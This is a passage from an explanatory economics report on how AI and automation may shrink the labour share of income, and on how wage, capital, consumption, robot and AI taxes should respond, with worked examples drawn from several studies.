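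Incomes would then be as unequal as the ownership of capital, or more so. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel expect it to gain little from automation.

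If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep saving a larger share of their income and earning higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing companies now stay private for longer and admit only large investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

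Small differences would then compound. If one family's fortune grows by 10% a year and another's by 8%, the ratio between them rises about sixfold every century, and no rise in wages would offset this. Eventually almost everything would belong to people who were very rich at the transition and saved the most afterwards, or to their heirs. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could prevent this.

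For inequality to grow without limit, the labour share must vanish and differences in saving or returns must last. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could narrow the gap in returns by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but they doubt that the gap would close.

### Why the share might stop short of zero

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may push σ above 1 and that capital's share could rise a long way. But in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that the share would reach practically 100% only if machines replaced people perfectly in everything or capital grew without limit relative to labour.

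Perfect replacement means an infinite σ, with no task left in which people have a comparative advantage. (Even then, competition pushes the wage only down to the cost of a machine that does the same work, so labour becomes worthless only if that machine is almost free.)

Albrecht objects to the idea of limitless growth in capital because savers add capital only while its return covers both the cost of waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year, and the value that machines lose. Machines might lose 5% of their value a year to physical wear, and AI hardware another 20–30% to obsolescence. With a loss of 30% and a waiting cost of 3%, a dollar of capital must earn 33 cents a year, however much capital there already is.

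The case of σ = 2 shows how much depends on this hurdle. If a dollar of capital earns 40 cents a year before depreciation today, that return will fall as capital accumulates, but never below 16 cents.

- If savers need 33 cents, accumulation stops once capital per worker has doubled, and labour keeps 52% of income.
- If they need 20 cents, it stops at 36 times today's capital, and labour keeps 20%.
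- If they need 14 cents, it never stops, and labour's share goes to zero.

Albrecht's point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, though. AI hardware loses value quickly because each new generation does the same work for less money. If a machine's price falls by three quarters, it has to earn only about 8 cents to repay its buyer, which is below the 16-cent floor. The competition workers face depends on the number of machines, not their dollar value, and that number could keep growing.

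Customers may also go on paying people to nurse, teach or play football, even if machines can one day do these things as well. According to Trammell and Patel, if human work remained a bottleneck for some important goods and services, people would spend a growing part of their budgets on it as everything else became cheap, and labour's share of income could rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Albrecht treats the future demand for human services as an open question.

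Lasting demand for human services would protect wages more reliably than it would protect labour's share of income. Suppose households always spend a fifth of their budgets on services that only people can provide. Labour then gets at least a fifth of all consumption, however good machines become. Its share of total income could be smaller, because the owners of capital may reinvest most of what they earn. If 80% of national income went into machines built by other machines, labour would get a fifth of the remaining 20%, which is 4%. But in an economy 100 times as large as today's, with the same number of workers, that 4% would be almost seven times what workers earn now.

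The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, does not expect labour's share of income to fall far. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* argues that workers who lose jobs to machines move into new occupations, as they did after earlier inventions, and that the American labour share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. Trammell and Patel accept this history but disagree with ITIF about whether it will continue once machines can also do the new jobs.

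ITIF also calculates that tax revenue could withstand a large fall in the labour share. The share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in one year, or to about 21% by the tenth year, for revenue to be below its starting level. These thresholds are so low partly because ITIF assumes growth of a little over 4% a year, which includes inflation. With growth of 2% after inflation, the same method gives about 39% for the tenth year. A government whose costs rise with the economy would also need more revenue than it started with.

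### Wages can rise while the share falls

A worker's pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises if output per worker grows faster than the labour share shrinks. In the example with σ = 2, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker cuts the labour share from 60% to 13% but makes each worker 21 times as productive, so wages rise to 4.6 times their old level. If workers also received a good part of the capital income, their wages would be small by comparison.

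Autor and Kausik argue that the fall in the share can itself raise wages. Automation gives workers a smaller slice of output, but it lets firms make more use of plentiful capital, which raises output. In the simplest case, with σ = 1, the log of the wage is

log λ + (1 − λ) log k

plus a term for productivity, where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. Lowering λ raises the wage whenever λ is greater than 1/log k. With $250 of capital per hour, that level is 18%. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the level that maximises wages in all twelve countries they studied, and that its decline accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

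Autor and Kausik's estimate assumes that productivity stays the same when λ changes, but what that assumption means depends on the units used to measure capital. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.25, its log is negative, and the formula implies that automation lowers wages. The sign of their result therefore depends on measuring capital in dollars, and nothing in economics requires that unit. They also say they would expect wages to fall if labor's share fell because firms gained market power.

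Faster growth can make up for a large fall in labour's share of income. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a September 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, starts with a labour share of 60% and growth in output per person of 2% a year without AI. If AI raises growth to 5%, output after ten years is 34% higher than it would have been, so the share can fall to about 45% before workers as a group lose anything. At 10% growth, output is more than twice as high and the share can fall to 28%, or to 13% if that growth lasts twenty years.

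The post also considers a scenario in which AI displaces three quarters of labour income and labour's share of income drops to 22.9% after ten years of 10% growth. Workers as a group would then need a transfer of only 5.3% of GDP to be as well off as without AI. But if growth stayed near 2%, any large fall in labour's share would leave workers with a loss of almost the same size.

These totals hide losses in particular occupations, as Marginal Revolution acknowledges. They also compare workers only with what they would have had without AI. In the 22.9% scenario, capital income is about four times what it would otherwise have been, so people who live on wages fall far behind shareholders even though they lose nothing in absolute terms.

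### The latest figures

American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which cites Commerce Department data. This year is on course to be the first in which their share is below half since records began in 1929. The share was 53.0% in 2021, 51.5% in 2023 and 50.9% in 2025, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. In the third quarter of 2026, real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% and corporate profits rose by $206 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

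A narrower measure leaves out farms, government, non-profit institutions and owner-occupied housing. For that part of the economy the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), gives a preliminary labour share of 53.0% for the third quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. (News reports had earlier given 52.8% for the second quarter, before the bureau revised its data.)

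The decline began long before generative AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the same measure at 63.9% in early 2000. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Autor and Kausik list the usual explanations, including technology, globalisation, the growing dominance of large firms, weaker unions and an ageing population.

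AI alone does not seem to explain the recent rise in profits either. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics, 292% in chemicals (mostly drugs) and 590% in fossil fuels. Over the same period, GDP rose by 53.5% before adjusting for inflation.

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, the same as its average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent gains predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. AI may still have contributed to the fall in the labour share, but the national accounts divide income into pay, profits and rent, with no separate entry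 for income from AI.

Average pay after inflation rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.1%, so workers became slightly better off even as their share of output shrank. Hours worked rose by 0.2%. Americans as a whole have not begun to stop working, although pay could be falling or jobs disappearing in the occupations that AI affects most without this showing up in the averages.

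## What happens to the cost of taxing wages as the labour share falls?

A fall in the labour share does not by itself make workers less sensitive to taxes. Even if wages were only 5% of national income, workers might cut their hours sharply when taxes rose.

The best flat tax on wages, t = (1 − G) / (1 − G + e), depends on the elasticity, e, and on G, the average welfare weight, with people counted in proportion to their wages. The labour share does not appear in the formula. With e = 0.25 and G = 0.6, the best rate is 62% whether wages are 60% or 5% of national income, but the tax raises 37% of national income in the first case and 3% in the second.

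### The most that a wage tax can raise

Korinek and Lockwood study this decline in a model where people differ in how productive their work is and in how much capital they start with. The government can tax wages, consumption, capital income and initial capital, each at one constant rate, and it pays out the revenue as a universal transfer. Output, Y, depends on capital, K, and labour, L:

Y = A·K^(1−λ)·L^λ

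Here A is productivity and λ is the labour share. Since σ is 1 in this function, accumulating capital does not change the labour share, so automation enters the model as a fall in λ.

To find the most revenue a wage tax can raise, Korinek and Lockwood hold the capital stock fixed and assume that labour supply falls by e per cent when the share of their wages that people keep falls by one per cent.

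- Labour supply is then proportional to (1 − t)^e, and output to (1 − t)^(eλ).
- Wages are a fraction λ of output, so revenue is t·λ·Y, which is proportional to t·(1 − t)^(eλ).
- Raising the rate by a tiny amount, dt, increases revenue by a proportion dt/t, but shrinks the wage bill by a proportion eλ·dt/(1 − t). Revenue peaks where the two are equal.

That happens at t = 1 / (1 + eλ), and revenue is then λ / (1 + eλ) of output. With e = 0.5, the results are:

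| Labour share | Revenue-maximising rate | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 98% | 4.9% |

Korinek and Lockwood put total American tax revenue at about 25% of GDP. On these assumptions, a wage tax alone could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29%, even at a rate of 87.5%.

Wage tax revenue could still grow in dollars if output grew enough. If the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, output would have to become nearly five times as large to keep the largest possible revenue the same in dollars. But Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, expects that such a boom would make capital income enormous and probably concentrated, so governments would want to tax more than just wages.

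The rate in the table rises towards 100% even though e is the same in every row. With capital fixed, when people work fewer hours there are more machines for each remaining hour, so hourly pay rises. If hours fall by 10% when the labour share is 60%, hourly pay rises by 4% and the total wage bill drops by 6%. When the labour share is 10%, the same fall in hours raises hourly pay by 10%, and the wage bill drops by only 1%.

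This cushion may not last, because less work also lowers the return on capital. If owners respond by investing less, capital shrinks until each hour of work has as many machines as before and pay returns to its old level. Robots that clean for $2 an hour would also remove the cushion, by holding cleaners' pay at $2 however few cleaners there were. In both cases the wage bill falls as fast as hours do, and the revenue-maximising rate is 1 / (1 + e), or 67%, at any labour share. Revenue still falls with the labour share. A 67% tax raises 40% of output when the labour share is 60%, and less than 7% when it is 10%.

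### What a wage tax wastes

A 50% tax on an hour that pays $40 leaves the worker with $20. She gives up every hour that is worth more than $20 to her as free time, although an employer would have paid up to $40 for it. If her free time is worth $21, society loses $19. If it is worth $39, society loses $1. On average the loss is about half the tax. The number of hours lost is roughly e·t/(1 − t) of the hours people still work, so the deadweight loss is approximately

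½ · e · t² / (1 − t) · λ · Y

With e = 0.3 and t = 50%, the loss is 7.5% of the wage bill. That is 4.5% of output when the labour share is 60% and 0.4% when it is 5%. (The approximation is a little high. If the elasticity is exactly 0.3 at every wage, the losses are 3.7% and 0.3%.)

As the labour share falls from 60% to 5%, revenue shrinks as fast as the loss does, from 30% of output to 2.5%, so the loss stays at 15 cents for every dollar raised. A planner who rejects a higher wage tax at a 60% labour share because it wastes too much per dollar has the same reason to reject it at 5%.

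The labour share matters more for transfers that the government funds from taxes other than those on wages. If a universal transfer halves the hours people work, output in Korinek and Lockwood's production function, with capital fixed, falls by 34% when the labour share is 60% and by 3.4% when it is 5%. So as the labour share falls, a generous transfer reduces output much less, even though taxing wages to fund it is no more efficient than before.

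The 3.4% figure assumes that the capital stock stays fixed. In this production function, machines always need some human work, so halving that work lowers the return on them. If owners then let their capital shrink until the return recovers, output eventually falls by half at either labour share. The lost output overstates the harm, because owners can consume what they no longer invest, but the harm is still substantial. Output would fall less if machines could do whole jobs without people.

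### Who receives the income from machines

G is unlikely to stay the same as wages shrink. The formula for the best rate can also be written

t / (1 − t) = (1 − G) / e

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, this governs the combined effect of taxes on wages and consumption, since both reduce what an hour's work will buy. (The conference slides that Korinek and Lockwood presented in September 2025 have e in the denominator, as here. The 2026 paper has 1 + e, which could never give a rate above 50%, even if nobody responded to taxes at all.)

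Suppose that, without taxes, half the population would earn $20,000 and half $100,000. Machines produce the rest of national income, and the elasticity of earnings is 0.25. A utilitarian who measures wellbeing by the log of consumption would choose these wage taxes, ignoring income effects:

| Labour share | Everyone gets an equal share of machine income | High earners get all the machine income |
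|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 60% |
| 30% | 28% | 67% |
| 5% | 8% | 72% |

In the middle column, differences in pay have less effect on consumption as the labour share falls. At a 5% labour share, everyone receives more than $1 million a year from machines, so high earners consume only about 6% more than low earners. A wage tax then has little inequality to reduce, and the planner has no reason to discourage work for its own sake.

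In the right-hand column, the people with high wages also own the machines. They are so rich that a dollar of their wages has a very small welfare weight, so the planner taxes wages at 72%. But wages are 5% of national income, so the tax raises just 3.6% of national income. It is a poor substitute for a tax on machine income, which the planner in this example cannot use.

Korinek and Lockwood's planner can do better by taxing consumption, because people who live on their capital pay this tax. At the best rate, people who started with more capital no longer have lower welfare weights on average. The wage tax is then needed only to address differences in pay, as in the middle column.

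A maximin planner would set a 73% wage tax in every cell of the table, because machine income does not change the rate above which raising the tax stops helping low earners. The utilitarian planner's wage tax therefore moves further from 73% if everyone shares in machine income, and closer to it if only the rich receive it.

### One tax on all income

Now suppose the government taxes wages and capital income at the same flat rate. If the share people keep rises by one per cent, wages rise by e_L per cent and capital income by e_K per cent. Wages are a fraction λ of the total, so total income rises by

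e = λ·e_L + (1 − λ)·e_K

This elasticity belongs in the flat-tax formula, and G now weights people in proportion to their total income. At a 60% labour share, workers' response matters most. At 5%, workers' response hardly matters, and the best rate depends almost entirely on how the owners of capital respond.

With e_L = 0.25 and G = 0.6, the best rates are:

| Labour share | e_K = 0.1 | e_K = 0.5 | e_K = 1 |
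|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 53% | 42% |
| 30% | 73% | 48% | 34% |
| 5% | 79% | 45% | 29% |

Automation raises the best tax rate if capital responds less to taxation than labour does, and lowers it if capital responds more. Estimates of capital's response vary too widely to show which is the case.

G would probably fall as well, because capital is distributed much more unequally than wages. In the right-hand column, where capital responds strongly, suppose G drops from 0.6 to 0.3 as the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. The best rate is then 42% at both labour shares, because the greater inequality offsets the greater response.

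An income tax may also reduce capital more as the labour share falls. In the long run of Korinek and Lockwood's model, people save until the return after tax compensates them for waiting. Under a 50% tax on all income, capital therefore has to earn twice as much before tax (ignoring wear and tear), which requires it to become scarcer. If people's hours do not change and the labour share is 60%, capital must fall by 68% for the return to double, which lowers output by 37%. When the labour share is 30%, the return rises more slowly as capital shrinks, so capital must fall by 90%, which lowers output by 80%.

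On these assumptions, the flat rate that raises the most revenue in the long run equals the labour share, so it is 60% in the first case and 30% in the second. This rate falls as labour's share falls, whereas the revenue-maximising rate on wages alone rises. Like Chamley and Judd's result, this one depends on people planning over an infinite horizon, and it describes a point that an economy might take decades to reach.

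A government could tax wages and capital income at separate rates, but a large gap between the rates would give people a reason to relabel their income. If wages faced a 95% tax and profits a 30% tax, a self-employed consultant would take her income as profits. After the United States cut its top individual tax rate below the corporate rate in 1986, many businesses changed their legal form to be taxed at the individual rate. High taxes on a shrinking wage bill would therefore collect less than the formulas for wages alone imply, although the tax on profits would recover part of the loss.

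### Workers who are close to stopping

So far the elasticity of labour supply has stayed constant as wages shrink. One might expect it to fall towards zero, since people with plenty of other income have little reason to care about taxes on their wages. But in the example of the cleaner who earns $20 an hour, the opposite happens until he stops working:

| Other income | Hours with no tax | Elasticity of hours | Revenue-maximising tax on his wages | Revenue |
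|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,750 | 0.14 | 65% | $16,700 |
| $40,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 29% | $3,400 |
| $70,000 | 250 | 7 | 6% | $170 |
| $80,000 | 0 | none | none | $0 |

If a worker has no income besides his wages, the income and substitution effects of a pay cut cancel, and his hours stay the same. Once most of his income comes from elsewhere, a pay cut hardly makes him poorer, so he works less. The elasticity of his hours with respect to his pay grows without limit as his hours approach zero, and once he stops working, he has no wages for the government to tax.

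The revenue-maximising wage tax rate therefore falls to 6% for the cleaner, whereas in Korinek and Lockwood's model, where e is constant, it rises to 95% and beyond.

People would reach the stopping point at different times, so the economy's overall response depends on how many are close to it. For *Reservation Raises*, Mui and Schoefer (2019) surveyed 2,071 Americans and about 3,500 Germans. They asked what change in pay, lasting one month, would leave each person indifferent between working and not working. They asked most people with jobs to imagine taking the month off without pay and then returning, and people outside the labour force to imagine a job with a bonus on top of the first month's salary. By ranking the answers, Mui and Schoefer could count how many people would want to work at any level of pay.

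Many people were close to indifferent between working and not working. In the American survey, a 1% pay cut would reduce the number who wanted to work that month by 5.7% (an elasticity of 5.7), and a 10% cut would reduce it by 17% (an elasticity of 1.7). A 10% pay rise would increase it by only 9.6%. The German answers showed the same pattern, with the two cuts reducing the number by 9.4% and 12% and the rise increasing it by 4%.

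When Iceland suspended its income tax for a year, take-home pay rose by about 17%, and other researchers inferred an elasticity of 0.42 from the effect on employment. The American survey gives a fairly close figure, 0.6, for a rise of that size. But AI that lowers wages, or a government that raises taxes on them, would reduce take-home pay, and the survey found larger responses to cuts than to rises. Estimates from tax holidays may therefore be too low for the transition.

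The highest elasticities in Mui and Schoefer's survey are too high to use for the long-run effects of taxes. People may be willing to skip a month's pay when their job is waiting for them, but a permanent pay cut would make them poorer, and many would have to keep working. Mui and Schoefer describe the short-run elasticity they measure as an upper bound on the long-run elasticity that matters for taxes. The answers are also hypothetical, and suspiciously many Americans named a change of exactly 50%. The survey still establishes that a sizeable group of workers is near the margin between working and not working. A large transfer would weaken the main reason why a permanent cut has less effect than a temporary one, because people who could live on the transfer would not have to keep working.

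The deadweight loss from wage taxes could therefore rise before it falls. With a 50% tax, an elasticity of 0.3 and a labour share of 60%, the loss is 4.5% of output. If the elasticity has risen to 1.5 by the time the labour share is 30%, the loss is about 11%. At a 5% share it would be under 2%, even at the same elasticity. The loss grows during the transition whenever the elasticity rises proportionally faster than the labour share falls. It might come down sooner if the last people still working were those most attached to their jobs. There would be many such people, since most workers in the survey were some way from being indifferent about whether to work.

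Low-paid workers are the most likely to stop working. With $40,000 of other income and no tax, the surgeon on $100 an hour would still work 1,800 hours. The tax rate that collects the most revenue from her is 68%, compared with 29% for the cleaner with the same other income. During the transition, a government could get closer to both rates by taxing low earnings lightly and charging high rates only on incomes that only people like the surgeon reach. As the transfer grew, the government could exempt more and more of the lowest-paid workers while losing little revenue.

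Weinzierl thinks that helping displaced workers will be a bigger problem than finding a new tax base. He suggests subsidising work through large negative tax rates, which could cover activities that people find meaningful but nobody pays for today.

Such subsidies partly pay for themselves today because people lose benefits when they take a job. A universal transfer would remove that saving, because people would keep the transfer when they took a job. If the cleaner pays no tax on his wages, the government loses no wage-tax revenue when he stops working, so the argument for paying him to keep working must depend on whether the work is good for him or for other people.

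## Should AI and robots be taxed while many people still work?

Wage taxes and transfers change what people keep after employers have set their pay, whereas a tax on machines affects the pay itself. If robots cost more, employers want more of the workers robots would replace, and those workers' pay rises relative to everyone else's.

When the government cannot tax each kind of work at its own rate, a tax on AI and robots may be worth a little waste in production if it makes redistribution easier. Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem rules out such a tax, because taxing what firms buy from one another makes production wasteful, but it assumes that the government can set those separate rates. Real income taxes charge a clerk and an engineer the same on the same earnings.

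### How a robot tax makes redistribution cheaper

Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $50, and both work 2,000 hours a year. The clerk earns $40,000 and the engineer $100,000. The engineer could match the clerk's earnings by working only 800 hours. If she values each of the 1,200 hours she would save at $30, she will keep working full time only if she ends up with at least $36,000 more than the clerk. The government can therefore leave the clerk with at most $52,000 of their combined $140,000, and the engineer must keep at least $88,000.

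Suppose a tax on robots raises the clerk's pay by 1% relative to the engineer's. The engineer then needs 808 hours instead of 800 to earn as much as the clerk, so cutting back to the clerk's income frees up eight fewer hours, worth $240. The government can therefore narrow the gap between their after-tax incomes by $240, and she will still work full time. An income tax changes how much each of them keeps but has little effect on how long the engineer would need to work to earn a clerk's income.

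The cost is that firms produce less when they use fewer robots. Say firms spend $10,000 a year on robots for this pair of workers and cut that by 2% for each percentage point of tax. A tax of p per cent then wastes about p² dollars a year, by the same triangle that gives the deadweight loss of a wage tax. If each point also raises the clerk's relative pay by 0.05%, the gap can narrow by $12 per point:

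| Robot tax | Gap narrows by | Output lost | Clerk | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $24 | $4 | +$10 | −$14 |
| 6% | $72 | $36 | +$18 | −$54 |
| 12% | $144 | $144 | $0 | −$144 |

The waste grows with the square of the tax rate and the benefit only in proportion to it, so some tax is worthwhile in this example for anyone who wants to help the clerk at the engineer's expense. The best rate is 6% for a maximin planner, 2.9% for a prioritarian (β = 1, with log c) and 1.5% for a utilitarian with log c. The last two choose lower rates because they also count the engineer's loss. The tax does little for the clerk in any of these cases, since even the maximin rate is worth only $18 a year to him.

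### What happens when robots replace the middle

João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles made this argument in 2017 with a model of routine workers, non-routine workers, and robots that can take over routine tasks. *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2018), which reached the same argument independently, reports that in the 2017 model robots should be taxed only while routine workers still do some of those tasks. Once routine workers stop working, they earn nothing, and a non-routine worker such as an engineer could match that income without working, whatever robots cost. A tax would then reduce output without easing the incentive constraint.

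Guerreiro and his co-authors found that the best robot tax is up to 10% when the income tax can take any shape, and up to 30% when a simpler income tax is combined with an equal payment to everyone. Thuemmel calls their numerical examples mostly illustrative, because routine and non-routine workers start with the same wage and in equal numbers. A different criterion would change the rate but not the direction of the result, because all three planners want to move money towards the lower-paid group.

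With more than two kinds of worker, it is not even clear whether robots should be taxed or subsidized. Thuemmel's model has manual workers such as cleaners at the bottom, routine workers such as clerks in the middle, and cognitive workers such as engineers at the top. Robots mainly replace the routine workers. Taxing robots raises clerks' pay relative to engineers', which helps redistribution. But it also raises clerks' pay relative to cleaners', which makes redistribution harder. Clerks can then match a cleaner's earnings in fewer hours, so the government has to leave a wider gap between them.

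A planner's values decide how these two gaps compare. Take equal numbers of people consuming $20,000, $50,000 and $200,000, as in the earlier table of welfare weights. If the upper gap can narrow by a dollar, the government takes a dollar from each engineer and shares it equally among everyone. If the lower gap can narrow by a dollar, it takes a dollar from each clerk as well. Per engineer, the gains are worth:

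| Planner | Upper gap narrows by $1 | Lower gap narrows by $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Prioritarian | $0.97 | $1.56 |
| Maximin | $1.00 | $2.00 |

So, leaving aside the lost output, a utilitarian will accept a robot tax that widens the lower gap by up to 80 cents for every dollar it narrows the upper gap. The limit is 62 cents for a prioritarian and 50 cents for a maximin planner. More concern for the poor raised the robot tax in the example with two workers, but here it can turn the tax into a subsidy.

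Thuemmel fits the model to American wages and to evidence on how industrial robots affected them, and finds that the best robot tax is positive but small. If people cannot change occupation, the best tax is 1.8%, and introducing it is worth $21.14 per person per year. If they can, some non-routine workers move into routine jobs because the tax has raised pay there, and their arrival reverses part of that increase. The best tax then drops to 0.86% and the gain to $9.22. In both cases the government also raises marginal income tax rates on low and middle incomes and lowers them at the top. Thuemmel concludes that the results do not make a strong case for taxing robots.

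Costinot and Werning arrived at robot taxes of about the same size with a formula that contains no welfare weights. According to Thuemmel, it needs only elasticities (including the response of wages to robots), the shares of income that go to each input, and marginal income tax rates. The formula can omit the weights because it assumes that the income tax is already the best one for whatever the government values, so the tax rates reflect those values. Its answer is therefore only as reliable as that assumption. Tuomala and Weinzierl found that existing American taxes fit none of the three planners well. Each planner would first choose a different income tax, and the formula would then give a different robot tax.

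In both studies, the best robot tax falls as robots get cheaper, even though inequality grows. The example of the clerk and the engineer suggests why. Suppose spending on robots rises fivefold, so a given tax wastes five times as much, and the clerk's pay halves relative to the engineer's. The engineer would now need 400 hours instead of 800 to match the clerk's pay, so each point of tax narrows the gap by $6 instead of $12. If nothing else changes, the maximin rate falls from 6% to 0.6%.

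*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes Thuemmel's result differently, as a subsidy when automation is new and a tax as machines become cheap and inequality widens. In the 2018 paper, the tax is small and fades. If both descriptions are accurate for different versions of the model, the sign of the tax depends on details that nobody knows precisely.

### AI that replaces office workers

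Industrial robots took over work in the middle of the pay scale. AI may do more to replace programmers and accountants, who earn more than most manual workers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) study this case in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*. Their model includes cognitive workers, manual workers, AI, and traditional capital such as assembly lines and buildings. They assume that more AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay, and that more traditional capital raises it.

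As long as cognitive workers are better paid than manual workers, the government wants to redistribute money away from them. The amount it can take is limited because they can choose to work less and earn only as much as a manual worker. AI lowers their relative pay, so they would need more hours than before to earn that amount, which makes this option less attractive. AI therefore helps the government redistribute, as the robot tax did in the clerk's case. The best policy is to subsidise AI, tax traditional capital and subsidise cognitive work.

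The best policy reverses once AI has pushed cognitive pay down far enough. Suppose a programmer's pay drops from $50 an hour to $15, while a cleaner still earns $20. The government now wants to take from the cleaner and give to the programmer, but the cleaner could get the programmer's transfer by working only 1,500 hours and earning the same $30,000. A tax on AI that raises the programmer's pay to $15.30 an hour would raise those hours to 1,530, making it less attractive for the cleaner to cut back. Under these conditions, Growiec and his co-authors find that the government should tax AI and subsidise traditional capital and manual work.

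Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point for taxing AI as the moment when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, which they expect could happen soon. Their proof uses a slightly different condition. Nobody in the model can change type, and the condition for the tax is that the incentive constraint binds for manual workers, meaning that they are the ones tempted to earn as little as the other group. If neither group is tempted, the terms that produce a tax or a subsidy disappear and the best rate on AI is zero. A government that watches only for cognitive workers moving into manual jobs could therefore act at the wrong time.

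The model's planner is a utilitarian who weights everyone equally. A prioritarian or maximin planner would switch from subsidy to tax for the same reason, though not necessarily at the same moment, and would probably choose larger rates. The model gives no figures for any of these planners.

Who owns the machines probably matters more than the choice of criterion. The planner distributes everything that capital produces, so no shareholders in the model grow rich on AI. A government with no better way to tax shareholders would have a reason to tax AI even while cognitive workers were still well paid. Growiec and colleagues say that universal transfers leave their results unchanged. This is because the planner already sets each person's total consumption, so calling part of it a universal transfer changes nothing. Their claim does not cover a government that can only add a transfer to existing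 taxes.

### A tax code that already favours machines

Even without a robot tax, governments influence the choice between people and machines by taxing them at different rates. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The upper figure also counts benefits that people lose by working. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of a machine sooner, account for about half of the decline.

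Suppose an employer pays $40 for an hour of work. At a 25.5% tax rate, the worker keeps $29.80 and the government gets $10.20. A machine can do the same work for $39, so the employer buys it and saves a dollar. If the worker finds another job at the same pay, society is a dollar better off. If she ends up without work, and her free time is worth about what she took home, society saves a dollar but loses $10.20 in tax revenue, partly offset by the small tax on the machine.

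This matters for automation that is barely profitable for the firm, since a machine that did the job for $10 would leave society better off even if the worker never worked again. For that reason, Acemoglu and his co-authors distinguish a tax on automation from a tax on capital. A tax on all capital also makes machines more expensive in tasks they do far better than people, while an automation tax falls only on machines used in tasks where people still have a comparative advantage.

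Their preferred reform is to tax labour at 18.22% and capital at 26.65%. They estimate that it would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption, because people who work more give up free time. Capital gets the higher rate because the supplies of capital and labour respond to taxes about equally, while other problems in the labour market already hold employment down. At these rates, there is no reason to tax automation as well, which agrees with Diamond and Mirrlees.

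If the government leaves existing taxes alone, the best automation tax is 10.15%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so reduced its cost by more than 10.15%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. Combining a 12.9% automation tax with a cut in the capital tax from 10% to 8.39% would raise employment by 1.59%.

All of these rates come from a model with a single representative household, so the three planners would choose the same ones. The model's government uses taxes only to pay for a fixed amount of spending. A government that also wants to help low earners needs revenue for transfers, and it may tax high wages at more than 18.22% to get it. Acemoglu and colleagues say they are concerned with employment, not redistribution. Their case for an automation tax would still apply to a redistributive government whose wage taxes push people out of work, but their estimate of the best labour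 tax would not.

Economists and advocates also dispute how large the bias is. In October 2026, the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* gave 25.5% and 5% as the rates today, relying on the 2020 paper. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes higher business taxes, replies in *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* that it is unclear whether capital bears the lighter burden, citing work by Gabriel Zucman and Emmanuel Saez in which capital taxes were higher than labour taxes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, rejects the claim that the tax code undertaxes capital.

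Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. An average tax rate on all capital income includes taxes on houses, old factories and the profits of established firms. A company deciding whether to buy software instead of hiring a bookkeeper compares the tax on her wages with the tax on the software, so the relevant rates for that choice are those on equipment and software. Those rates are little help in judging whether the owners of capital as a group pay enough tax.

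In Europe, the gap between labour and capital tax rates also affects public budgets. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, fit a model to the 27 members of the European Union and suppose that automation raises output by 12%. Income moves from wages to capital, which these countries tax more lightly. If public services such as schools and hospitals grow with demand, the budget deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of output. If governments hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. In the first case, Slovak and Greek budgets worsen over three times as much as Dutch and Luxembourg ones, mostly because the tax gap differs between countries. This is a reason to narrow the gap, but not to single out robots.

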